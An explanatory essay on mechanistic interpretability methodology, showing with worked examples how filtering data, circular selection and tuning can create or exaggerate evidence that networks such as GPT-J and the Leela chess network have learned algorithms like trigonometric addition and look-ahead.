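# How data filtering and tuning can mislead studies of learned algorithms in neural networks

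## What does it mean to say that a network has learned an algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the network does well on examples of some task, such as predicting the next word of a text or choosing a chess move. Nobody can tell just by reading the weights how the trained network does the task. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Researchers in this field sometimes report a *learned algorithm*, a step-by-step procedure that a network carries out internally and that came from training rather than from a programmer. For instance, they have reported that a chess network looks ahead to later moves, and that language models run gradient descent (a standard way of fitting a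 model to data by small corrections) on the examples in a prompt.

Reports like these rest on measurements, and before measuring anything, researchers make many decisions, such as which inputs to keep and how to tune their instruments. Most of these decisions are sensible and some are unavoidable, but they can also create evidence for an algorithm that isn't there or hide evidence for one that is. To judge when that has happened, we first need to know what it means to say that a network has learned an algorithm.

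Saying that a network has learned an algorithm is a claim about how it produces its answers, not only about how accurate they are. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of an information-processing system: its goal, the representations and algorithm it uses to reach that goal, and the physical or software medium that runs them. A table of 10,000 stored answers and the column method taught in schools would both add any two whole numbers below 100 without error. Researchers can't distinguish the two by accuracy alone, so they look inside the network. What counts as finding the algorithm is not fully settled. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, complain that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

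### The basic measurements

A network processes its input in *layers*, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. GPT-J, a language model with about six billion weights, has 28 layers. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. When GPT-J processes "7 + 5 =", for example, each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for the 7 alone. An *attention head* is a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. In this example, a few heads in GPT-J's middle layers move information about the 7 and the 5 to the equals sign, where the answer has to appear. The other main part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time.

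A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from activations. Given the activations for "The cat meows for dinner", a part-of-speech probe might output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.

*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations on one input with those from another. For example, researchers can run GPT-J on "7 + 5 =", store its activations for the 7, insert them while it processes "31 + 5 =", and check whether its score for 12 goes up. *Ablation* removes or neutralises part of the computation to see what depends on it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) set all but about 1% of the neurons in GPT-J's MLPs to their average values, and the model still completed 80% of its addition prompts.

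### Four claims of rising strength

"The network has learned algorithm X" can mean at least four things, and a study of a game-playing agent shows how much they differ. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent has no explicit model of the game's rules, but Bush and colleagues concluded that it plans, using something like a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

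The weakest claim is that the information can be decoded. The evidence is a probe that succeeds on new inputs and does better than the same kind of probe could without access to the network. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the bare board, and it did far worse. A good score means little without such a baseline. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", in which a strong enough probe could identify an object from the retina even though the retina does not recognise objects. The paper also cites an experiment in which probes decoded a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half the inputs, so decodable information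 need not matter to the task.

The next claim is that the information affects the output. Testing this requires an intervention and a control intervention of the same size. Bush and colleagues added the direction found by a probe to the agent's activations, to push it onto a needlessly long route. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels for the agent's own path, compared with 27.8% for random directions. For the path of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The gap is convincing, but the control is less reliable than its average suggests. The 27.8% comes from five random probes with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have steered the agent in over 40% of the levels. The 200 levels of each type are also just 25 originals, reflected and rotated.

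Showing that a component affects the output still does not show what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. The paper notes that after researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss. The measured change in output then reflects both the head's contribution and this compensation.

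The third claim is that the network carries out the steps of a named algorithm. To support it, researchers need to find the algorithm's intermediate results, in the right order, and show that changing one changes the next as it would in this algorithm but not in rival ones. Bush and colleagues have less evidence for this claim. Their case for two-way search consists mostly of worked examples in which the decoded plan grows from a box or from a target, together with the finding that decoded plans become more accurate when the agent gets extra time to compute. This evidence fits search, but it would also fit many other kinds of gradual refinement. They rightly describe this part of their analysis as qualitative.

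The third claim has a deeper difficulty. To say that some activations "are" an intermediate result, researchers need a translation from activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the translation is unrestricted. In its experiments, even networks with random weights passed the matching test almost perfectly. So a match is evidence only if the researchers restricted the translation in advance. They usually restrict it to linear maps, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that neuroscientists disagree over whether linear maps are too permissive or too strict.

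The strongest claim is that the algorithm explains the network's behaviour across the ordinary range of inputs. Supporting it requires a sample of the inputs the network would normally meet, failures included, and an estimate of how much of the behaviour the algorithm accounts for. Handcrafted Sokoban levels with one short route and one long route cannot supply this, and a thousand more of them would still be evidence for the first claim only. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) argues more generally that whether a claim about mechanism can be established depends on what the experiment touches and on the logic of the claim, not on the amount of data.

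### Claims that outrun their evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a related ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and the counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If editing the layer causes refusals, the edit works under the tested conditions. This does not show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways may also produce refusals.

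The first two of the four claims above match the lower rungs of this ladder. The fourth is partly about when a result carries over to other inputs, a question of scope that Joshi and colleagues treat separately.

They also ran a pilot study of 50 papers, comparing the rung of each claim's language with the rung of the method behind it. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because the paper described a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour (a circuit is a subset of components said to produce the behaviour). They add that this is not evidence that the findings are wrong, and they describe one strongly worded paper whose results several groups have replicated.

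The figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the primary annotations under human oversight. Joshi and colleagues got 47.0% when they recoded some conventional phrases as harmless, and they call 47 to 54% the robust result. But when seven language models classified the same claims from the same instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus 4.5's own rate dropped to 42%. The classification often depends on a single verb. The study's codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, while the same paper's checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. I think it is still safe to say that overstatement is common, though its exact frequency depends on how one codes the language.

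### From raw data to a published claim

The addition study by Kantamneni and Tegmark is useful to follow step by step because they report their choices in unusual detail. They claim that language models add using the "Clock" algorithm. On a dial with ten marks, a hand that starts at 7 and turns by 5 marks lands on 2, the last digit of 12. Several dials with different numbers of marks, plus a straight line for rough magnitude, determine the whole sum. They make choices at seven points: the data kept, the inputs altered, the layer, the probe, the metric, the reference algorithm and the tuning.

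They began with all 10,000 problems *a* + *b* for numbers from 0 to 99, so that every answer would be a single unit of text for all three models they tested. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly. For the patching experiments, they kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, to reduce noise. This is a *filter*, a rule that decides which data an analysis keeps, and it excludes about 1,950 of GPT-J's problems.

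To see how GPT-J represents numbers, the researchers looked at the output of its first layer, which earlier work had found important for numerical tasks. It showed repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because its signal was large and partly because people count in base ten. The *reference algorithm*, the known procedure they compared the network with, also came from outside the data. It was the Clock, which other researchers had proposed for small networks trained on a simpler kind of addition.

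Their probe runs from numbers to activations instead of the other way round. It approximates the activations for *a* as

h(*a*) = C · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/T₁), sin(2π*a*/T₁), …, cos(2π*a*/Tₖ), sin(2π*a*/Tₖ)]

where the T's are the periods, k is the number of periods, and C is a matrix of coefficients that they fitted to the data. They call this shape a helix. To test it they altered inputs by swapping the first number, patched in the helix's approximation in place of the true activations, and averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. The metric was the rise in the score of the right answer. Either of these last two choices could have moved the result, since patching, as Hu and colleagues note, can vary with the way researchers corrupt the input and with the metric.

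At its best layer, the helix with all four periods raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true activations and 3.09 for a polynomial. The strongest alternative was principal component analysis, a generic method of compressing data. With the same number of dimensions, it raised the score by 6.13, but it did better than the helix on three of five other numerical tasks.

*Per-setting tuning* means choosing free parameters afresh for each setting instead of fixing them once for all settings. A *setting* is one condition under which researchers make a measurement, such as a layer, a task, a model or a number of examples. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix separately at each layer. For each number of periods, k, they also picked the combination of periods with the best average patching score, then compared methods on that same score. They chose the best of four options for one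 period and the best of six for two. Among the competing methods, only a variant of the helix without its straight line was tuned this way. The headline comparison uses all four periods, which allow only one combination, so this selection doesn't affect it. Holding out part of the data made no meaningful difference, and a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect.

After studying the helix, they turned to the algorithm. They ranked GPT-J's 448 attention heads by effect and kept the top 20. Patching these gave 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448. For the MLPs, they set a stricter threshold of 95% and kept 11 of 28. The early MLPs in this group appeared to build the helix for *a* + *b*, and the later ones appeared to turn it into an answer.

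The evidence on addition in GPT-J supports some of the four claims better than others. It is strong for the claim that the helix affects the output, but incomplete for the Clock's steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the computation that turns the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b*, which is the addition itself. They also allow that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models, even though Llama adds best, at 98.0% accuracy. "Language models use trigonometry to do addition" is a broader claim than this evidence supports.

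### Limited scope or manufactured effect

Filtering and tuning can produce *spurious evidence*, a result that seems to support a learned algorithm but would have appeared even if the network had not learned it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which probing and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

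Discarding data does not by itself produce spurious evidence. The addition study kept only correct answers, so its patching results apply to GPT-J when it adds correctly. They cannot show whether GPT-J also uses the Clock when it gets a sum wrong, which Kantamneni and Tegmark examine separately in an appendix. Readers who know about the filter can allow for this limit in scope. But if the study had kept only the prompt pairs on which patching in the helix raised the score, the average would have been positive even if the helix did nothing, because the filter would have selected for that result.

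Many real filters fall between these two. A filter can select on something other than the measured effect and still correlate with that effect. Filtering for correct answers probably does this here, since the right answer starts with a high score on prompts that the model gets right, which leaves patching more to restore. Researchers can find out how much this matters by applying the same filter to something that lacks the algorithm. The polynomial scored less than half as much as the helix on the same filtered prompts, so the filter may have inflated both scores but is unlikely to have created the difference between them.

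## How can discarding data create evidence of an algorithm?

A network can often reach the right answer in more than one way, so keeping only its right answers also changes the mix of methods in the data. Suppose that a network has three ways to solve chess puzzles. Looking ahead works on 10% of puzzles, an easy cue such as an undefended queen works on 50%, and a complex pattern memorised in training works on 20%. Each method works or fails independently of the others, and the network solves a puzzle if at least one of them works.

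All three fail on 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of puzzles, so the network solves 640 out of 1,000. Looking ahead works on 100 of those, or 15.6%. Suppose a researcher who wants harder puzzles discards the 500 that the easy cue solves. The network solves 140 of the remaining 500. Looking ahead works on 50 of those 140 (36%), and only the memorised pattern works on the other 90 (64%).

| Invented example | All puzzles | Solved puzzles | Solved puzzles where the easy cue fails |
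|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 140 |
| Easy cue works | 500 (50%) | 500 (78%) | 0 |
| Looking ahead works | 100 (10%) | 100 (15.6%) | 50 (36%) |
| Memorised pattern works | 200 (20%) | 200 (31%) | 100 (71%) |

The network hasn't changed, but looking ahead now works on more than one in three of the remaining puzzles, up from one in ten before the filter. The memorised pattern has become more common by the same factor, about 3.6, and still works on twice as many puzzles as looking ahead. So the filter rules out the easy cue but doesn't help decide between the other two. Without independence, the filter could favour the memorised patterns, if they mostly cover hard puzzles, or looking ahead, if they mostly cover easy ones. A researcher who doesn't know what the patterns are can't tell which it favours.

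This becomes a problem when a measurement responds to both methods. Suppose a second network has the same easy cue and memorised pattern but cannot look ahead. The researcher patches the square where a later move will land. The pattern includes that square, so the effect is 0.5 when the pattern works and zero otherwise. The average effect over all 1,000 puzzles is 0.1. The filter keeps 100 puzzles, and the pattern works on all of them, so the average rises to 0.5. The researcher could easily mistake this larger effect for look-ahead, although the measurement was ambiguous even before filtering.

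In the first example, if neither the cue nor the pattern explains a solved puzzle, the network must have looked ahead, because the example allows only those three methods. A real network may have others that nobody has thought of, so ruling out the cue and the pattern doesn't show that it looked ahead.

Keeping only solved items also discards evidence that could count against an algorithm. Algorithms often have characteristic errors. If a network adds column by column and sometimes fails to carry, its wrong answers should be off by exactly 10 or 100, whereas errors from looking up stored answers need not follow that pattern. Researchers can't see this difference in a dataset of only correct sums. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that if at least one explanation perfectly answers every question researchers ask about a network, asking fewer questions may increase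 the number of perfect explanations but can't reduce it. Errors can also be evidence for an algorithm. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports signs of look-ahead in chess puzzles that a network solves in its intermediate layers and then gets wrong.

### Keeping only items with a single right answer

Researchers who train a probe need a correct label for every item, so they often drop items with more than one good answer. Suppose a probe has to predict a player's second move from a network's activations before the first. In 30% of positions, the opponent has only one sensible reply. In the other 70%, the opponent has two equally good replies, and each calls for a different second move. Even if the network has a perfect plan and the probe reads it perfectly, the activations can't show which reply the opponent will choose, so the probe is right only half the time in those positions.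 The best possible accuracy is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%. If the researchers keep only the positions with one sensible reply, the best possible accuracy rises to 100%.

This is a good reason to filter, and Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give it for one of their filters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, since without a forced reply nobody could predict the later move well. But a forced reply also makes the later move easier to guess without any plan. Suppose a crude rule like "take back on the same square" gives the right second move in 60% of the forced positions and 30% of the others. Filtering then raises the rule's accuracy from 39% to 60%. A probe with 60% accuracy would be impressive on the unfiltered positions, where the ceiling is 65%, but no better than the crude rule on the filtered ones.

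### Circular selection

The filters so far depend on whether the network succeeds or on the item's properties. In *circular selection*, researchers instead choose data or components by a measurement and then report that same measurement as the finding, which can produce a large apparent effect when no real one exists.

Take 1,000 attention heads, again invented, none of which has anything to do with the task. A researcher tests them on a limited sample of prompts, so each head gets a score that is pure chance, and the scores form a bell curve around zero. She keeps the highest-scoring heads. Their average, in standard deviations, is

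mean of kept scores = φ(z) / q

where q is the share she keeps, z is the cut-off, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. If she keeps the top 10%, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the mean is 1.75 standard deviations. If she tests the same heads on new prompts, their expected mean is zero. A stricter cut-off makes things worse, since the top 1% have a mean of 2.67.

The prompts have to be new because a trained network normally computes the same activations every time it processes the same prompt, so repeating the test on the old prompts would give 1.75 again. The new prompts also have to be more than altered copies of the old ones. For example, randomly splitting the reflected and rotated Sokoban levels of Bush and colleagues would put versions of the same level on both sides of the split.

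The criticism of circular selection comes from neuroscience. A brain scan measures activity in around 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers study only some of them in detail. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, shows what can go wrong, using scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, which looks like a careful test. The classifier identified both the object's category and the person's task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

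When they put random numbers through the same analysis, they got equivalent results. They had used both the training data and the test data to choose voxels, before separating the two. Once they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the category stayed at about 75%. The mistake had therefore created the task result and exaggerated a real category result.

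Circular selection can mislead even when researchers have found a truly active region. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, then used the same data to test for a difference between A and B. This test was significant at the 5% level in 20 out of 100 simulations, four times the expected rate. Some voxels at the edge of the region were selected only because chance had raised their response to A.

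They also looked at all 134 brain-scanning papers of this kind that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%). They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because some of the distortions may have been small and some of the main claims may not have depended on them.

Circular selection can be hard to recognise. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes researchers who find that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, and who then group the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The neurons that started low now appear to respond to the treatment, but some of them were low only by chance and would have become more active without it. Removing outliers can also create a false effect if the rule for identifying them depends on the outcome.

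Interpretability researchers run into this problem when they search a network for its important parts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies one head in each of three language models. To choose the heads, the study replaced every head's output with an average and picked the head in each model whose replacement most reduced the model's preference for one candidate word over another. The paper warns that the chosen head's large effect is "selection-conditioned", meaning that it partly reflects the selection method.

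Choosing by a different measurement avoids the circularity. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studies how a cue planted in a prompt sways a model's answer. It chooses a layer without using the effect of an intervention, because that would bias the later test of whether the effect is specific to the cue. However, this rule can't distinguish a layer that uses the cue from one that only encodes it.

A better solution is to select on one set of inputs and measure on another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 144 heads. The five heads that ranked highest in the first set had a mean effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log probability) in the second, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random. The head rankings in the two sets had a correlation of 0.974, so chance played very little part in the selection.

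This result addresses only the objection that the study was circular. Ablating the five heads harmed the copying task under study, but it also harmed an unrelated arithmetic task. The two effects differed by 0.139 nats, and ablating random heads can produce a difference that large. The heads may therefore matter to the network in general rather than to copying in particular. Testing on new inputs removes the part of an effect that is due to chance, but a real effect will recur on new inputs whether or not its explanation is right.

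When new data are not available, researchers can sometimes correct for the selection itself. Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote in 2009 that researchers still needed to develop methods for this. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reviews selective inference, the field that has since developed around the problem and now covers cases from choosing variables in a regression to detecting regions of interest.

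### Lost denominators

Kriegeskorte and colleagues compare circular analysis to retouching photographs. By contrast, they compare selective reporting to taking many photographs and showing only some. Each photograph is accurate, but the viewer may get the wrong idea of the whole.

For an average effect, the relation between the part and the whole is simple:

overall effect = (share kept × effect in kept data) + (share dropped × effect in dropped data)

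Suppose a filter keeps 2.5% of the data, and the effect is 2.0 in the kept data and zero in the rest. The overall effect is then 0.025 × 2.0 + 0.975 × 0 = 0.05, a fortieth of what a study would report from the kept data alone. If the effect in the dropped data were also 2.0, the study would report the same figure, but the overall effect would be 2.0. The overall effect could even be about zero, if the dropped data had an opposite effect of just −0.05. Collecting more data that passes the filter would narrow the error bar around 2.0, but the effect in the dropped data would remain unknown.

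Filters that look mild individually can together remove most of the data. A researcher who keeps the 40% of items that are difficult, then the 25% of those that the network solves, then the 25% of those that have a unique answer, ends up with 2.5% of the original items. If a paper reports only the last filter, the researcher will appear to have kept a quarter of the data.

Sometimes researchers can't fill in the missing term because their method gives no result on the items they drop. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its answers. The paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that its examples are successes from a biased sample. In one example, the model is writing a rhyming couplet, and features for possible rhyme words (internal components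 that stand for those words) become active before it starts the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or their tool missed the plan. If all the positive cases are genuine, the model planned in somewhere between half and all of these poems. Most filtered studies don't give readers enough information to work out even a range this wide.

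### When a selected sample is enough

Filtering can still be legitimate, mainly because researchers can study a rare mechanism only where it operates. If a network looks ahead on 10% of puzzles, about 90% of the puzzles in a random sample will involve no look-ahead, and the average effect over the sample will be small even if look-ahead is decisive whenever it occurs. Jenner and colleagues give this reason for choosing difficult chess puzzles. They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they point out that human players also judge many positions without calculating.

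Filtering can considerably reduce the number of measurements a researcher needs to detect an effect. Suppose that, in the first invented network, looking ahead adds 1 to a noisy measurement and nothing else adds to it. The average is 0.10 over all puzzles and 0.36 over the 140 that remain after filtering. The number of measurements needed to detect an average is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so with equal noise she needs about one-thirteenth as many on the filtered puzzles. If she also counts the puzzles she collected and discarded, filtering still reduces the total by a factor of about 1.8.

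Whether discarding data is a problem also depends on the claim she wants to make. "This network sometimes looks ahead" is an existence claim, so one solid case is enough to establish it, however she found that case. In the same way, one black swan shows that some swans are black. She needs a representative sample only if she wants to know how common such cases are. Jenner and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues both call their results existence proofs, and a claim of this kind doesn't require knowing how many cases the filtering removed.

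An existence claim doesn't need a representative sample, but it does need at least one case in which the evidence favours the algorithm over rival explanations, and filtering doesn't provide one. In the first invented example, 64% of the filtered puzzles involve no look-ahead at all, and an average over all 140 can't identify which ones do.

Lindsey and colleagues provide a good example of evidence for an algorithm. They gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it correctly completed with "Austin". It could have done this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. When they suppressed the model's features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The two-step account predicts this, and it is hard to see why it would happen if the model had only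 memorised the pair. The prompt was hand-picked as a success, but that doesn't weaken the inference about this prompt. They also decided how to label and group the features before measuring the effects of changing them, which limits circular selection. They found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time, so they don't claim that the two steps fully explain the answer.

The example cannot show how often the model reasons this way. Lindsey and colleagues write in their introduction that the model "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally. That may be true, but successes from the quarter of prompts where the method worked are not enough to establish it.

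## Did filtering create the evidence that a chess network looks ahead?

The chess study by Jenner and colleagues is a good place to check for these effects because they published their thresholds and reported some results separately for different kinds of puzzle. Other researchers have also since run the same tests on other puzzles.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" examines Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. The researchers studied only the network, which takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. Without search, a slightly smaller version of this network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs. People have to think several moves ahead to play that well, so the researchers asked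 whether the network had learned to do something similar within its 15 layers.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. If each player's turn counts as one move, the 1st and 2nd moves land on g6 and the 3rd lands on h4. Leela has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine the activations for h4 for signs of the rook's move while Leela was choosing the knight's.

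### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They then applied three filters, two of which use Little Demon 2, a much weaker chess network with 390,000 weights, compared with Leela's 109 million.

| Filter | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle is hard | The weak network gives each of the player's moves at most 10% | Easy puzzles may not need look-ahead |
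| Leela solves it | Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | If Leela fails, nobody knows which line it considered |
| The reply is forced | The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | Otherwise the 3rd move depends on the reply |

Only 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed all three filters. The weak network could solve most of the others, but the paper doesn't give a count for each filter.

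The first filter usefully covers the 3rd move as well as the 1st. This makes the 3rd move harder to guess by a crude rule, because any such rule that the weak network has learned fails on these puzzles. In the example, the weak network can't find the rook's move even when it sees the board after the pawn has taken the knight.

That benefit depends on whether the researchers used the thresholds they reported. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reuses the dataset and builds on the published code, but describes the filters differently. By Cruz's account, the weak network must give the 1st move a probability below 5% and the reply a probability above 70%, with no limit on how easily it finds the 3rd move. If Cruz's description is right, many of the 3rd moves could be obvious once the first two have been played, as a checkmate often is. Predicting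 them would then be less impressive. Cruz doesn't comment on the difference.

### Choosing the altered boards

For activation patching, the researchers also needed a second board to take activations from. They generated a few hundred altered versions of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They then filtered these versions too:

- The alteration had to reduce Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10%.
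- It could not reduce the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2.
- It could not make the position much better for the player. The limit was a rise of 0.1 in the difference between Leela's estimated chances of winning and losing.

The researchers chose the board that changed the weak network's move probabilities least from those that passed. They wanted changes that matter for a subtle reason, which Leela detects but the weak network doesn't.

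The log odds of a move with probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so they are 0 at 50% and −2.2 at 10%. Leela gives the move a probability of at least 50% in every puzzle and below 10% on every altered board. Replacing all of a layer's activations at once must therefore reduce the log odds by at least 2.2 in every puzzle. The filter guarantees that patching will have a large effect somewhere, but not that the effect will be on the 3rd move's square, so comparing squares with one another is not circular.

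The filter may still bias the comparison. It rejects alterations that the weak network responds to, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the 1st move lands. In the knight example, a change that the weak network doesn't respond to is more likely to spoil the rook's later move, perhaps by letting a black piece guard h4. The activations on h4 would then matter both to a network that looks ahead and to one that has memorised a pattern in which h4 must be safe. This is a guess about the typical altered board, but if it is right, the filter helps patching find the 3rd move's square whether or not the network looks ahead.

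### The three lines of evidence

The first line of evidence comes from patching one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square of the 3rd move reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the 1st move's square and the altered square. Those largest effects averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it sets one fixed square against whichever of the 61 matters most in each puzzle.

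The second line of evidence concerns an attention head called L12H12, the 12th head in the 12th layer. When the researchers patched each of Leela's 360 heads in turn, this one had by far the largest average effect. A head in Leela has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, which control how much information moves from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

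A related experiment used 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. The researchers blocked information from leaving the 3rd move's square through the heads that match the piece due to land there. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The experiment needed a further filter, which kept only puzzles whose best line continues after the 3rd move, so that the move would have consequences to analyse.

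The third line of evidence is a probe that predicts the 3rd move from Leela's activations. The researchers trained it on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. The researchers found that the probe's learning rate, size and other free parameters had essentially no effect on its accuracy, so tuning is not a serious worry.

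The untrained copy shows that the probe doesn't compute the 3rd move entirely by itself. But a trained network that recognised patterns without looking ahead would also pass this control. Jenner told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that if the probe were the only evidence, he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about mechanism. He also said that removing the direction the probe had found from Leela's activations often harmed its play, but so did random changes to the activations. The probe is therefore evidence that Leela's activations contain the 3rd move, but the case that Leela uses it depends on the other two lines of evidence.

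### Did the researchers tune the filters?

Jenner and colleagues write that they chose the puzzle filters and thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and judging whether they seemed interesting, and that they "did *not* tune this procedure based on any interpretability results". They write the same about the filters for altered boards, and call the exact cutoffs somewhat arbitrary.

Erik Jenner, who led the project, writes in the team's post about the paper on the forum LessWrong that they first used tactics puzzles without the weak-network filter. Some results were promising, but they were very noisy and the effects were often small. Discarding the puzzles that a weak network could solve "made our results instantly cleaner". When the researchers patched in activations from unrelated positions, many parts of the network seemed important. Making small, subtle changes to the board by hand gave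 more useful results, and they then used the weak network to automate the search for such changes.

The two accounts are compatible. The researchers may have decided to filter only after the unfiltered results disappointed them, without ever adjusting the 10% or the 50% to improve a result. They also had a good reason to filter regardless of the results, since nobody expects a network to calculate when a simple cue is enough. But the filtered dataset was not their first attempt, and readers couldn't learn that from the paper alone.

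Cleaner results don't favour look-ahead over complex memorised patterns either, since removing the easy puzzles would concentrate both.

The post also describes what happened without the filter. The effects were weaker and less regular, but the researchers had seen them on some of the puzzles before they added the filter. This suggests that the filter enlarged an existing effect. Numbers would make this more convincing, but neither the post nor the paper gives any.

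### A dataset full of captures

Jenner and colleagues reported that the filters changed the mix of puzzles. The 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones, because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. Often the player has sacrificed that piece, as with the knight on g6. The weak network probably has trouble with sacrifices, so a filter for puzzles it can't solve selects for sacrifices.

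This matters because the effects are generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the rest. To see how much of the patching result the change in the mix could explain, suppose, as a worst case, that patching the 3rd move's square had no effect in the other 17% of filtered puzzles. The average of 1.88 would then come entirely from the 83%, where the effect would have to be 1.88 / 0.83 ≈ 2.27. With the original share of 47%, the average would be 0.47 × 2.27 ≈ 1.1, which is much lower than 1.88 but still about twice the 0.55 for the other squares. So the extra captures can't have created the patching result on their own. However, the calculation corrects for only this difference, and the filtered puzzles are also harder than the original ones in other ways.

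The result for L12H12 is less robust, because it reverses in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, setting the other 4,095 weights to zero does more harm than removing the one weight that is supposed to carry information back from the 3rd move. The researchers rightly point out that this compares thousands of weights with one, but the same lopsided comparison made the result so striking on the full dataset. They also suggest that the head may do a different job in these puzzles. They report the split results in an appendix and the combined results for all puzzles in the main text.

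Cruz took the splitting further and sorted puzzles by the pattern of squares on which the moves land:

| Pattern | What happens | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that replied | No single head stands out |
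| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | No single head stands out |

Patching the 3rd move's square had the largest effect in pattern 112, followed by 123 and then 122. Head L12H12 was more important when the line led to checkmate, while in longer puzzles head L12H17 was more important when the line didn't.

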